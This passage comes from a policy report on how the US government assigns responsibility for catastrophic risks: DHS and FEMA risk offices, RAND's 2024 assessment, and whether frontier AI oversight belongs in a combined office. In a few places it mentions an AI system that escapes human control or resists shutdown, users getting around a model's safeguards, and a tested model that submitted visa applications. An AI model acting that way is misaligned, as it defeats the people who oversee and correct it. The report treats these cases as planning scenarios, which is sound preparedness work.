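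The officer Brandt proposes would need a wider mandate to fill the gap in responsibility for catastrophic risk. An officer who only combined agencies' existing risk profiles would probably produce a list headed by cybersecurity, staffing and failing programs, since those are what agencies report. The officer would have to start from harm to the country, use a scale that did not hide rare events, and be able to add dangers that no agency had listed. The officer would also need the authority to name an owner for dangers that several agencies share, which Brandt's proposal does not provide.

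A president could create a federal chief risk officer without Congress, but the post would be as easy to undo as the White House's cost-benefit guidance. OMB already has a federal chief information officer who plays a similar role for technology. Brandt hoped that a chief risk officer would help enterprise risk management (ERM) reach its tenth anniversary in July 2026 in good shape. No administration appointed one, and OMB dropped the ERM requirement four months before the anniversary.

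## The Department of Homeland Security as a home

In the 2022 Act, Congress gave DHS the job of producing the national assessment that agencies' own risk profiles cannot provide. DHS opened in 2003 and has more than 260,000 employees. Several of its offices had already tried to compare threats facing the whole country, and most of those offices have since closed or shrunk. FEMA, which is part of DHS, has a steadier record, but it mainly prepares for disasters that strike one region at a time.

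### Risk offices since 2007

In 2007 DHS set up an Office of Risk Management and Analysis, with about $10 million a year, to give its agencies common methods. The office published a shared vocabulary and a guide to managing risk, but the agencies kept their own models. In 2010 a National Research Council committee reviewed the department's risk work and concluded that only its analysis of natural disasters was good enough to support decisions. DHS closed the office within about six years of opening it and moved the remaining work to its policy staff.

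The closest forerunner of the assessment in the 2022 Act was the Strategic National Risk Assessment of 2011. DHS led the work, which compared 23 types of event, including floods, pandemics, cyberattacks and nuclear terrorism. Analysts estimated how often each might happen and the deaths, injuries, financial losses and psychological distress it would cause. The department published only a short summary without most of the numbers. The threshold for inclusion was low, at only about $100 million in losses for an earthquake. The list omitted supervolcanoes and nuclear war, although it included a volcano in the Pacific Northwest and nuclear terrorism. The assessment could help rank ordinary disasters and attacks, but it did not cover most global catastrophic risks, and DHS never turned it into a regular publication.

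DHS must also review its strategy every four years. GAO criticized how the department had analyzed risk for the 2010 and 2014 reviews, and in 2016 the department's policy office asked RAND, a nonprofit research organization, for a better method. RAND's *Homeland Security National Risk Characterization* (2018) described a way to identify the greatest risks and use them to set priorities among the department's missions. DHS did not publish its next four-year review until April 2023, more than five years late.

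The newer National Risk Management Center opened in 2018 and became part of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the DHS agency that helps protect computer networks and infrastructure. In 2019 the center listed 55 "national critical functions," such as supplying water and generating electricity, so that analysts could study how a failure in one would affect the others. This approach is useful for catastrophic risk because very different disasters could disable the same functions. But in 2022 GAO reported that most of the officials and companies it interviewed were not involved in the project, did not know about it or did not understand its goals.

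The administration has since proposed cutting the center's funding by roughly 70 percent in its 2026 budget request, and CISA as a whole lost about a third of its staff during 2025. For 2027, the House Appropriations Committee recommended about $2.35 billion for CISA, nearly a fifth less than Congress provided for 2024. The committee's *Department of Homeland Security Appropriations Bill, 2027* (2026) describes the reductions as "strategic cuts" to work outside the agency's statutory mission.

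DHS created the Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office in 2017 by combining its nuclear detection office with most of its health affairs office, and Congress wrote it into law the next year. Its budget was more than $400 million a year, but in its early years its staff morale was among the lowest in the government. In 2021 the department's inspector general found that BioWatch, the office's system for detecting germs in the air, operated in fewer than half the states. The original law ran only until December 2023, and Congress then kept the office open through extensions. In 2025 the administration proposed closing it and dividing its work among other parts of DHS. The House Appropriations Committee lists no separate account for the office in the 2027 bill, which fits that plan, although some of the office's programs may continue under other accounts.

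The 2007 office and the National Risk Management Center had the same weakness. Colleagues and companies could ignore their analysis, and neither body controlled money that mayors or governors would fight to keep.

### FEMA's preparedness staff

FEMA's work has lasted longer. President Obama ordered a National Preparedness System in 2011 and made the Secretary of Homeland Security responsible for it, and the Secretary delegated the job to FEMA, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Preparedness*. FEMA publishes a yearly report on how ready the country is, using its own data and submissions from communities and federal departments. It also leads a national assessment of the worst threats and hazards, but the assessment covers only effects on the United States.

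FEMA's preparedness arm, called Resilience, had nearly 3,000 people in fiscal year 2024 and more than $7 billion from Congress. FEMA's *Resilience Rising* (2025) shows that most of Resilience's divisions run flood insurance, grants, and programs to reduce damage from natural hazards. Of its two best-known analytical tools, Hazus estimates losses from hurricanes, floods, earthquakes and tsunamis, and the National Risk Index ranks communities by their exposure to 18 natural hazards. Neither tool could estimate the damage from a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic.

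Current disasters also take preparedness staff away from planning. In 2024 the country had a new disaster declaration every two days on average, and FEMA's Resilience office sent more than 1,300 people to help with the response. A small unit for global catastrophes inside FEMA would probably lose staff during a bad hurricane season too, unless Congress barred the agency from reassigning them.

FEMA's exercises are a strength. Every two years it runs a National Level Exercise that ends with thousands of people from federal, state and local agencies practicing together. According to the Congressional Research Service's *National Level Exercises* (2024), the early versions all dealt with terrorists using weapons of mass destruction. After the failures in the response to Hurricane Katrina in 2005, Congress required a national exercise program by law. The 2022 exercise simulated a huge earthquake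 in the Pacific Northwest, followed by tsunamis and an oil spill, and a later one was to simulate a major cyber incident, according to Legis1.

FEMA does not publish the exercise results, so outsiders cannot tell whether agencies fixed the problems the exercises exposed. GAO found in 2020 that FEMA had no formal way to track such fixes nationwide and had completed reviews for only 29 percent of the disasters since January 2017.

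FEMA has also resumed planning for attacks by other countries. Kevin Lawhon, an Army officer who worked as a planner at FEMA headquarters from 2022 to 2023, describes this in *Back to the Future* (2024). When Russia invaded Ukraine, the White House made DHS responsible for coordinating preparations at home. DHS had deliberately kept its headquarters staff small, so it turned to one of FEMA's disaster teams. FEMA planners then used Cold War guides to write guidance on missile strikes and cyberattacks. They had to recover many of the old documents from former employees and the Library of Congress because the agency had not kept them in use. Lawhon adds that FEMA has too few planners to write a detailed plan for every danger, so it also trains a core group to adapt general plans quickly in a crisis.

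### FEMA in 2026

FEMA now has fewer people for this work. It lost about a tenth of its employees in the first five months of 2025, according to GAO. DHS went without regular funding for 122 days in fiscal year 2026, including the longest shutdown in its history, from February 14 to April 30. Many employees worked without pay, and the House Appropriations Committee wrote that the shutdowns delayed major projects.

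The administration also assigned some FEMA staff to immigration enforcement. In an investigative report, Democrats on the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee called for FEMA to recall them all. They also blamed Secretary Kristi Noem, who had not renewed a contract, for the collapse of FEMA's disaster call center after deadly floods in Texas. The report is partisan, but it cites internal FEMA memos that confirm the contract had lapsed.

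A presidential council on reforming FEMA wants states to lead disaster response and recovery, and wants to raise the damage threshold for federal aid. The American Society of Civil Engineers' *FEMA Reform Proposal Signals Major Shift in Disaster Policy* notes that most of the council's recommendations need action by Congress. A bill from the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee, the *FEMA Act of 2025*, would instead take FEMA out of DHS and make it an independent agency with cabinet rank, responsible for all hazards, including "catastrophic incidents."

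Neither plan would end federal disaster spending. The House's 2027 bill would give FEMA programs $34.1 billion, over $2 billion more than the previous year (Davidson, 2026, *House Republicans look to boost FEMA funding*). Most of that money would pay for relief after major disasters.

States may be able to lead the response to a flood or a tornado, but relying on them conflicts with the 2022 Act, which requires planners to assume that state and local governments are badly damaged or barely working. If FEMA gave up experienced response staff because states had taken over ordinary disasters, it would have fewer people for extreme disasters that states could not handle.

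### RAND's assessment for DHS

FEMA and the DHS science directorate assigned the first assessment under the 2022 Act to a research center that RAND runs for DHS under contract. RAND's *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, published in late October 2024, covers AI, asteroids and comets, climate change, nuclear war, severe pandemics and supervolcanoes. The Act does not name AI, but RAND chose to study it separately. RAND covered synthetic biology, the engineering of living organisms, under pandemics.

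Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) based their assessment on published, unclassified research, so outsiders can easily check it, but it leaves out secret intelligence on nuclear forces and biological weapons. For each hazard, the team described how a catastrophe might unfold and considered four kinds of harm: deaths, damage to ecosystems, the breakdown of economies and governments, and the loss of human capabilities such as health and control over one's surroundings. They looked beyond deaths because an event that killed relatively few people could still stop organized society from functioning.

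Their main findings were:

| Hazard | Likelihood | Evidence | Risk over the next decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Deeply uncertain | Little data or rigorous modeling | Increasing, by an unknown amount |
| Asteroids and comets | About 30 meters wide: every 100 years; 300 meters: every 100,000 years; 3,000 meters: every 10 million years | Geological record and telescope observations | Constant or decreasing |
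| Nuclear war | Published estimates for this century range from negligible to over 80 percent | Direct effects well understood, indirect effects less so | Increasing |
| Climate change | Warming of 2°C is likely; the chance of more than 4°C is below 1 percent | Good for near-term temperatures, weaker for tipping points | Increasing |
| Pandemics | Natural pandemics will become more common | Strong for natural outbreaks, weak for accidents and engineered germs | Increasing |
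| Supervolcanoes | An eruption of the largest class about every 15,000 years | Clear, but the geological record is incomplete | Constant |

The Act called for estimates of risk over the next 30 years. If the chance of a natural hazard in any one year is *p* and years are independent, the chance of at least one event in 30 years is 1 − (1 − *p*)^30. This gives about 26 percent for an asteroid that could destroy a city, 3 in 10,000 for one that could devastate a country, 3 in a million for one that could cause global devastation, and about 1 in 500 for a supervolcanic eruption. Ord's much lower figure for supervolcanoes, about one in a million per year, counts only eruptions that lead to an existential catastrophe. If both estimates are right, only about one in 67 supervolcanic eruptions would lead to such a catastrophe.

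Willis and colleagues chose not to center the assessment on probabilities, and their findings contain no combined figure for all six hazards. One main reason was the lack of evidence for several hazards, especially AI, which has no historical record. They doubted that asking experts for numbers would help much with such new or poorly understood dangers. The other main reason was that the six hazards arise from such different processes that ranking them by probability would hide more than it revealed. They preferred to describe chains of events, which show where someone could intervene.

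This caution is reasonable for AI, but the Act called for expert estimates of the combined risk, and its exception for estimates that are not "reasonably feasible and credible" applies only to individual threats. A wide range with a clear explanation would have been more informative to Congress than no figure. Without figures, OMB cannot use the assessment to compare the value of spending on pandemics and on nuclear war.

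RAND's researchers concluded that the overall risk had been rising and would probably keep rising. They named four factors that affect all six hazards: technological change, weak international governance, stalled human development, and interactions among the hazards. For instance, a severe pandemic could make war more likely, and a country recovering from nuclear war might be unable to deflect an asteroid. AI could help terrorists design a germ or help scientists develop a vaccine against it.

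Willis and colleagues sorted scenarios by the quality of the evidence and by whether the damage would be regional or global. They thought FEMA, DHS and other agencies could begin to organize useful responses to well-understood dangers that would cause regional damage, such as small asteroids, stronger hurricanes and the local effects of a supervolcano. For the other scenarios, including global nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI systems that humans cannot control, they called for new responses, new methods and stronger institutions. The 2022 Act made DHS responsible for assessing a group of dangers, most of which, according to its own contractor, go beyond what existing agencies can handle.

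The recommendations are broad. RAND's team wanted the United States and other countries to:

- use full risk assessments when managing these dangers;
- fund a coordinated federal research program to reduce the uncertainty;
- write plans where the evidence is good enough to support them;
- cooperate more with other countries;
- design plans that can change, because some uncertainty will never go away.

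They also favored measures that help against several hazards, such as stronger government capacity and civil defense. They did not recommend a new federal office or say which official should lead the research program. RAND's *Henry H. Willis* page lists related 2025 studies of risk analysis at DHS and of American adults' views of the six hazards.

### The dispute over climate change

The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. praised the assessment and emphasized that, in its chapter on climate change, RAND's researchers did not identify climate change as an existential risk and considered its worst effects mostly local or regional. They compared climate change with one published definition of a global health catastrophe, the death of a quarter of the population, or about 2 billion people. They found no study suggesting a single event on that scale and did not expect total deaths to reach that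 level even over a century. Pielke concluded that concern about the climate should not overshadow dangers that receive less attention, as pandemics did before COVID-19.

He is right about extinction, but his summary makes the findings sound more reassuring than they are. Willis and colleagues also considered a much lower threshold for global catastrophe, 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage, and noted that it seemed to leave out slow processes such as climate change. They expected climate risk to increase over the next decade and thought warming above 4°C was unlikely but could be catastrophic. Climate change can therefore be a global catastrophic risk under the Act without being an existential one.

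Pielke also called the assessment the first by the US government, but RAND cautions in its preface that the results do not necessarily reflect official DHS opinion or policy. The department could use the findings without having to defend them as its own.

### How much of the Act DHS has carried out

RAND's assessment appeared about ten months after the deadline for the Secretary's report to Congress. The department may have sent the four committees a separate report, but no public copy is known.

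| Duty under the 2022 Act | Deadline | Publicly known position |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment sent to Congress | December 23, 2023 | RAND's version published in October 2024; no separate DHS report known |
| Estimate of combined risk over 30 years | Same | None among RAND's findings |
| Full list of possible threats | Same | RAND covered six hazards |
| Forecast for the next ten years, in words and numbers | Same | Given mostly in words |
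| Catastrophic incident annexes | None | No sign of completion |
| National exercise to test the strategy | One year after the annex | No sign that FEMA has held it |
| Report on the exercise | One year after the exercise | Not due until FEMA holds the exercise |

DHS has probably not completed the annex, since the law does not make it secret and the department would have good reason to announce it. An annex or exercise could still exist without the public knowing, because some emergency plans are restricted and FEMA keeps its exercise results private. Planners could reuse parts of FEMA's separate annexes for nuclear incidents, biological incidents and long power failures. But each of those covers one type of emergency, while the Act requires a strategy for feeding, sheltering and protecting people after several kinds of infrastructure have failed together.

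FEMA took a long time to carry out a similar duty in the past. In 2006 Congress told it to revise an earlier Catastrophic Incident Annex and finish a detailed supplement, and GAO was still checking on that work in 2013. The new annex has no deadline, so DHS has even less reason to finish it quickly.

### The 2025 order on state and local preparedness

President Trump signed an order on preparedness, *Achieving Efficiency Through State and Local Preparedness*, on March 18, 2025. Its central idea is that states, cities and individuals should own and manage most preparedness, with the federal government supporting them. It called for a National Resilience Strategy within 90 days (by mid-June 2025) and a National Risk Register within 240 days (by mid-November 2025). It also ordered reviews of federal policy on infrastructure, continuity of government and disaster response.

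The register could supply some of what RAND's assessment left out. The order requires it to quantify natural and hostile risks to national infrastructure and its users, and to help guide federal budget priorities, state spending and private investment. That would tie risk estimates to spending decisions more directly than the 2022 Act does. But because the register would focus on infrastructure, it might give little attention to a pandemic that killed millions of people but left power stations and bridges undamaged.

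Trump's order gave the strategy and the register to the National Security Advisor, not to the Secretary of Homeland Security. The Secretary's main task is to propose simpler versions of the overlapping lists that agencies use in planning, including CISA's list of critical functions. The White House evidently wanted to compare national risks itself, even though DHS was already legally required to do similar work.

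The strategy did not appear by its June 2025 deadline, and there is no known public version of either the strategy or the register. The White House may have finished a classified register, which could guide federal budgets but would be of little use to the states and companies that are supposed to rely on it under the order. The work may also have been understaffed, since the National Security Advisor's staff shrank in 2025.

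### The case for and against DHS

The strongest argument for DHS is that it already has the legal duty and many of the people needed for part of the job. A new White House office might have 20 employees, but FEMA has regional offices that work with every state and years of experience in delivering food, water and shelter. The Congressional Research Service's *FEMA's Role in Federal Management of Non-Stafford Act Incidents* explains that the president or the Secretary of Homeland Security can also ask FEMA to coordinate the federal response to incidents outside ordinary disaster law. FEMA has done so for Ebola and for the arrival of Afghan evacuees.

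FEMA has another advantage in that governors and mayors receive billions of dollars in grants from it, which gives them a reason to defend it, and they have often done so. No one sued to save the White House pandemic office, but when the administration canceled Building Resilient Infrastructure and Communities, a FEMA grant program that pays for reducing damage before disasters happen, in April 2025, a group of states sued and won.

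When no disaster is under way, however, the department has little power over the agencies that could prevent one. RAND's list of ways to make a catastrophe less likely includes arms control, lower greenhouse gas emissions, safer laboratories, asteroid deflection and safer AI systems. Most of that work belongs to other departments and agencies. DHS could point out that an agency was neglecting a danger, but could not change that agency's budget or priorities.

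FEMA has more authority once a disaster begins. It can assign tasks to other federal agencies and pay them from its relief fund, and Lawhon notes that only the Secretary of Defense can refuse. But FEMA relies on the Pentagon more than on any other department. The Pentagon and the Army Corps of Engineers received 89 percent of the money for such assignments during COVID-19, and the Pentagon received 72 percent from 2005 to 2014. If the armed forces were unavailable, as planners are to assume under the 2022 Act, FEMA would have to replace its main source of aircraft, engineers and medical teams. Lawhon urges FEMA to start arranging civilian alternatives with the states.

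The department's leaders also have little time for rare dangers. The 2027 House bill would fund 22,000 Border Patrol agents and 41,500 immigration detention beds, on top of nearly $65 billion Congress had already given the border agency for long-term investment. DHS also runs airport security, the Coast Guard and the Secret Service. A secretary may face a crisis in any of these areas on a given day, but is unlikely to be fired over a late report on a rare danger such as a supervolcano. Terrorism has shaped the department's view of risk since it opened, and immigration has become the political priority.

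Divided oversight in Congress adds to the problem. The 9/11 Commission counted at least 88 committees and subcommittees with some authority over homeland security in 2004, and later counts exceeded 100. DHS officials spend much of their time responding to these committees, and no single committee can easily make the department focus on one neglected duty. The 2022 Act does not require the assessment to be sent to the House Homeland Security Committee, which knows the department best.

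A White House office would avoid some of these problems but would not necessarily last longer. DHS has closed or reduced several risk offices, and presidents have done the same to offices within their own staff. FEMA's relief operations and grants have survived, which suggests FEMA is a sensible place for the annex, the exercises and help for people after a catastrophe. FEMA is much less suited to deciding which dangers deserve money or pressing other departments to prevent them. DHS could still manage the research contract for the assessment if an official closer to the president had to respond to the findings.

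Making FEMA independent would complicate even this division, because the Secretary would still have to produce the annex, but most of the planners who could write it would no longer work for the department. Congress would need to amend the Act at the same time, and could also set a deadline.

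## Whether frontier AI belongs under the same office

No federal body has permanent responsibility for all the dangers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time). As of late 2026, several agencies and a temporary White House task force share the work. RAND covered AI in its assessment for DHS, but DHS contributes to federal AI work mainly through its cybersecurity agency, CISA. Anyone designing a catastrophic risk office has to decide whether the office should take over responsibility for AI, share it with another body or have no role in it.

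### How the June 2026 directives divided the work

In spring 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it chose not to release broadly because its hacking abilities were so strong. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called together the heads of the largest banks the same day. By early May the White House was reportedly considering a working group to oversee the testing of powerful models before release. Anthony Aguirre, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from technology, welcomed the idea in a statement published by Hardin (2026) in *White House working group on AI*. He wanted a compulsory review "with real teeth" and impartial experts to lead the group.

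President Trump chose a milder approach. Executive Order 14409, which he signed on June 2, deals mainly with cybersecurity and relies on companies to volunteer. Two guides explain how it works: the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, from an organization that places technical experts in federal offices. The main steps are:

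1. The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and protects military networks, works with other agencies on secret tests of a model's cyber abilities.
2. The NSA's director uses the results to decide whether the model is a "covered frontier model."
3. The developer can choose to give the government 30 days to examine the model before other trusted partners, such as infrastructure companies, receive it.
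4. A clearinghouse under the Treasury collects reports of software flaws and helps decide which ones to fix first.

On June 5 Trump also signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which tells military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster and help companies protect their models and data centers. Together the two documents divide the work like this:

| Body | Main tasks | Limits |
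|---|---|---|
| Treasury | Run the clearinghouse; help design voluntary arrangements for sharing models | Had done little AI policy work before 2026; made no specific request for clearinghouse money for 2027 |
| NSA | Help develop the secret tests; decide which models are covered; help companies secure their technology | An intelligence agency judging commercial products |
| CISA | Order civilian agencies to improve their defenses; supply tools to states and infrastructure companies | Recent staff losses; on its third acting director by June |
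| National Cyber Director | Advise at nearly every step | A few dozen staff, some of whom had recently left |
| Commerce Department's AI center | Advise on the tests and voluntary arrangements, through its parent agency | No task in the memorandum |
| Energy Department | Provide secure computing and a test range for national security uses | No task in the order |

Even these assignments are open to interpretation. The Congressional Research Service lists the NSA as the lead agency for the secret tests, while Horizon describes the Treasury, the NSA and CISA as joint leaders. Horizon found no role for the NSC in the order, but the Congressional Research Service includes it among the bodies involved in improving civilian agencies' defenses. Agencies may also disagree about who is in charge.

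Because the review is voluntary, a developer can refuse it. Thirty days may also be too short to find a serious problem. Since the tests measure cyber abilities, a model could be dangerous in biology without counting as a covered model. The order provides no new money for this work.

The government has used stronger tools. Horizon reported in June that the Commerce Department had used export controls to restrict foreign access to one frontier model. The Congressional Research Service mentions that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber abilities, probably in the same episode. Export controls can stop a company from serving foreign customers, but they are a poor substitute for a law that sets out when the government may stop a model's release and how the company can appeal.

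The Commerce Department's center had the most relevant experience, because it already tested models under voluntary agreements with the leading developers. It began as the AI Safety Institute, then became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and by November was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. OpenAI and others in the industry wanted it to keep a central role in testing, partly because it is a civilian body. According to an Associated Press story carried by PBS News, *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), a White House office had asked the center's officials to report to it informally. This arrangement could get test results to the president's staff quickly, but it could also discourage testers from reporting results the White House did not want.

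### The Clayton task force

On September 29, Trump and the chief executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord on what the administration calls "super intelligence." Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a four-point plan centered on independent audits and stronger internal controls. Trump called the accord "morally binding," but nobody can enforce it in court.

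A few days later Trump chose Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence since August, to lead a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Its founding document is a charter. According to Reuters' *Trump names intelligence chief Clayton as AI czar, to head task force* (2026), which relied on the Wall Street Journal's account of the charter, the task force must:

- review the risks of AI;
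- examine how the government learns about breaches, hacks and other incidents;
- recommend ways to strengthen the federal response under "existing authorities."

Clayton's AI task force has 120 days to report. According to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026), the report should determine what the federal government is responsible for. A catastrophic risk office would raise the same question, but the task force will answer it only for AI. The administration also intended from the start to prevent "overregulation" (AFP, *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'*, 2026).

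The members are much more senior than those of any body the 2022 Act would have produced. They include Vice President JD Vance, the secretaries of Defense and the Treasury, and the White House chief of staff. Reuters' list does not include the Secretary of Homeland Security, who is legally required to assess catastrophic risk. Clayton holds an office that Congress removed from the Act's list of participants. The two efforts therefore have no obvious connection, though both involve assessing some of the same dangers.

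Bao Yilong (鲍奕龙) reports on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn that the three vice chairs split the work by subject. Emil Michael, a defense undersecretary, deals with AI companies. Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office, deals with operators of critical infrastructure and other industries. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, covers consumer issues such as privacy and the protection of children. After the report, the task force may continue or hand its work to agencies.

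The task force held its first official meeting and adopted the charter on October 15, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). If the 120 days run from that date, the report is due on February 12, 2027. At the meeting, the members commissioned a study from the president's outside science advisers on three subjects: cybersecurity and infrastructure; biosecurity and other uses with both civilian and military value; and "model control and accountability." Nuclear weapons are not a separate subject, although an attack on nuclear warning or command systems could fit under cybersecurity.

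Some work began before the meeting. A State Department spokesman said that a model Anthropic was testing had submitted visa applications, and *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that the incident led to the task force's first "action." The task force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate late notification or inadequate fixes. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that Michael would build a system for companies to report problems early, while Clayton and the National Cyber Director would lead a group on the accord. The members did not discuss new laws or rules.

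On December 3 the task force's leaders met the signatory companies, with SpaceX now representing xAI, and agreed on dates for four goals. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) gives an end-of-December deadline for hiring outside safety auditors. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that standards for internal controls and reviews by company boards would follow in January. These are the task force's most specific results so far, but the companies choose and pay the auditors, and no known rule sets a consequence for a company that misses a deadline.

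Clayton's group is doing part of a permanent coordinator's job by assessing a risk, setting up a way for companies to send warnings, and bringing senior officials together. But it has no known budget authority, no duty to run exercises and no regular report to Congress, and a president can dissolve it at any time. Its short deadline has produced activity much faster than the 2022 Act did. The group has also shown that the president can bring several of his most senior officials together on a catastrophic risk without a new office, if he is interested in the risk.

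### Proposals for a body that deals only with AI

The Federation of American Scientists proposed expanding the Commerce Department's center into a much larger National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security. The new center would have its own secure computing facilities, test models for catastrophic dangers, carry out research, and send emergency assessments directly to the president and the NSC. The federation estimated that it would cost $155 million to $275 million to set up and $67 million to $155 million a year to run, for a five-year total of about $490 million to $1.05 billion.

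Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2025), an advocacy group, made a similar but shorter argument in an earlier submission to the White House. It wanted the same center, then still called the AI Safety Institute, to test foreign models and keep the White House informed about what the newest models could do. ARI considered biology and cybersecurity the most plausible sources of an AI catastrophe over the following four years.

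Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would put compulsory testing of AI models in the Energy Department, which has scientists and laboratories with nuclear expertise. Developers could not deploy models trained with more than a set amount of computation unless they took part, and violators would face fines of at least $1 million a day. The department would also have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight. The bill covers loss of control, weapons and threats to infrastructure, but only where AI is the cause.

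Two other measures are less useful as models for a catastrophic risk body. The Congressional Research Service cites the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025 as a bill that would require some evaluation before deployment, but the bill mainly addresses discrimination in areas such as jobs and housing. The draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026 covers transparency, assessment and security testing of frontier models.

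In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the bill would not require outside evaluators to have a license, and the government could block a model only by convincing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates thought the bill was weaker than the main one already before Congress. Anthropic said a provision overriding some state laws was not precise enough and agreed to rewrite it.

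Requiring a court's approval would protect companies from an arbitrary order by a hostile administration. But it is hard to prove that a danger is "imminent" when it builds slowly or nobody has seen it before. A judge might reasonably decide that a laboratory test is not enough evidence to stop a release, and by the time stronger evidence appeared, many people could already be using the model.

The government could also leave most of the work to the industry. Daws (2026) reports in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that Clayton may allow AI companies to set up a self-regulatory organization for safety and security standards. American stockbrokers already have one, which writes rules and disciplines members under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. That arrangement works partly because a federal regulator backs it, and no agency has the same powers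 over AI companies.

| Proposal | Who would have authority | Treatment of other catastrophic risks |
|---|---|---|
| Federation of American Scientists | Commerce Department, with direct access to the president in an emergency | Only as possible results of AI |
| ARI | Commerce Department's AI institute | Biological and cyber threats, where AI contributes |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Energy Department | Only where AI is the cause |
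| Anthropic's draft | A court, at the government's request | None among the reported provisions |
| Industry organization, in Daws | Companies, with Clayton's permission | None known |

Each of these proposals would improve the government's knowledge of AI, but none would assign anyone to compare the risk from AI with the risk from a natural pandemic, a nuclear war or an asteroid.

### The case for one office

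AI is unusual among catastrophic risks because it can make several of the others worse. It could help someone design a pathogen, attack a power grid or mislead a government during a nuclear crisis. An office that left AI out would therefore misestimate the other risks.

A simple calculation shows how large the error could be. Suppose 1,000 people have the skills to start an engineered pandemic, each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of trying in a given year, and one attempt in ten succeeds. The yearly risk is:

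1,000 × 0.00001 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1 percent.

Over ten years, the period for which the 2022 Act requires a forecast, that comes to about 1 percent. If AI models gave another 9,000 people the same skills and nothing else changed, the yearly risk would rise to 1 percent and the ten-year risk to about 9.6 percent. An analyst who used last year's number of skilled people would then underestimate the ten-year risk almost tenfold. These figures are invented, and the newcomers might be less capable than trained biologists.

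The same formula helps with spending decisions. If safeguards on AI models kept the number of capable people to 5,000, the yearly risk would be 0.5 percent. Checks on orders for synthetic DNA that halved the success rate would have the same effect. The government should buy whichever is cheaper, or some of both if neither is reliable. An AI agency would tend to recommend safeguards on models and a health agency better biological defenses, so someone responsible for both would be better placed to choose.

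Emergency planning is another reason to combine the work. In *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), Akash Wasil and colleagues examined whether the federal government could detect, prevent and respond to three kinds of emergency: an AI system escapes human control, a foreign government steals a powerful model, or users get around a public model's safeguards to develop biological weapons. They borrowed methods from counterterrorism, cybersecurity and pandemic planning, where experts also have to prepare without knowing exactly what will happen or when.

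In two of these three cases, much of the harm to the public would be familiar. People who lost electricity in an AI-assisted cyberattack would need the same water, food and medical care as those who lost it in a solar storm, so FEMA could use one plan and one exercise for both. The annexes required by the 2022 Act would also help. In the third case, where a system resisted shutdown, officials would need to find its copies and cut off its access to computers, which FEMA has no experience doing.

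This kind of preparation may also win political support more easily than regulation. CNAS (2025), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington defense think tank, presents managing AI risks as a way to support American leadership in AI. An administration that dislikes rules for AI companies could accept that argument and fund exercises, testing and better defenses, but it would be less likely to accept a regulator.

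Finally, AI could bring attention to a subject that usually gets little. A cabinet-level group met on AI within weeks of the president's decision, while the annexes are apparently still unfinished. If one official were responsible for both, interest in AI might help get the older work done.

### The case for keeping AI separate

An office created for all catastrophic risks could easily end up working mostly on AI, because AI is in the news every week, unlike risks such as supervolcanoes. Presidents gave the old emergency planning office work on oil and the wage freeze that was hard to refuse. AI work would be even harder to refuse because it would be part of the new office's legal mandate.

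The June order is some evidence that attention shifts quickly. Mythos was a cybersecurity scare, so the order gave most of its tasks to cyber agencies and the Treasury and included very little on biology. Horizon points out that few observers would have predicted the Treasury's role six months earlier, and that a similar shock in biology would bring in different agencies. If one AI danger can displace another within AI policy, an office that also covered asteroids and volcanoes would probably neglect them.

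Keeping AI out of a combined office would not fully protect work on other hazards from neglect. In 2026 the White House had no combined office, and AI still received far more senior attention than pandemic planning did. Separate staff and budget lines would protect that work better than a separate office would, and Congress could require them in the law creating a combined office.

A stronger reason for separation is that testing a frontier model requires engineers who could earn much more at the companies whose models they test, computers secure enough to hold a copy of the model, and people cleared to see classified information about weapons. A White House office with 20 employees could not do this testing, though it could read the results. If it hired enough people to do the testing, it would repeat the mistake of the 1958 merger.

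AI model reviews also run on a different schedule from other catastrophic-risk work. The government has 30 days to review a model under the June order, and the company may have a newer version ready soon afterward. The 2022 Act requires an assessment every ten years, and FEMA holds national exercises every two years. A combined office could handle both kinds of work, but its leaders would tend to deal first with whatever was due soonest.

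AI also involves a few companies with a great deal to lose. A body that could delay a release would face lawsuits, lobbying and accusations of favoritism. It would have to follow formal procedures, protect trade secrets and let companies appeal. Almost none of this applies to asteroid tracking or nuclear winter research. A coordinator who had advised the president frankly would be in an awkward position if a court later sought that advice as evidence.

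Helping companies and policing them are somewhat in tension, even within AI policy. Companies are more likely to report an embarrassing failure if the recipient cannot punish them. Clayton's task force has not fully separated these roles. One of its vice chairs, Ferguson, also leads the Federal Trade Commission, which can sue companies for deceiving consumers, so a company's lawyers would probably think carefully before approving a candid report.

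### An AI-assisted biological threat under both designs

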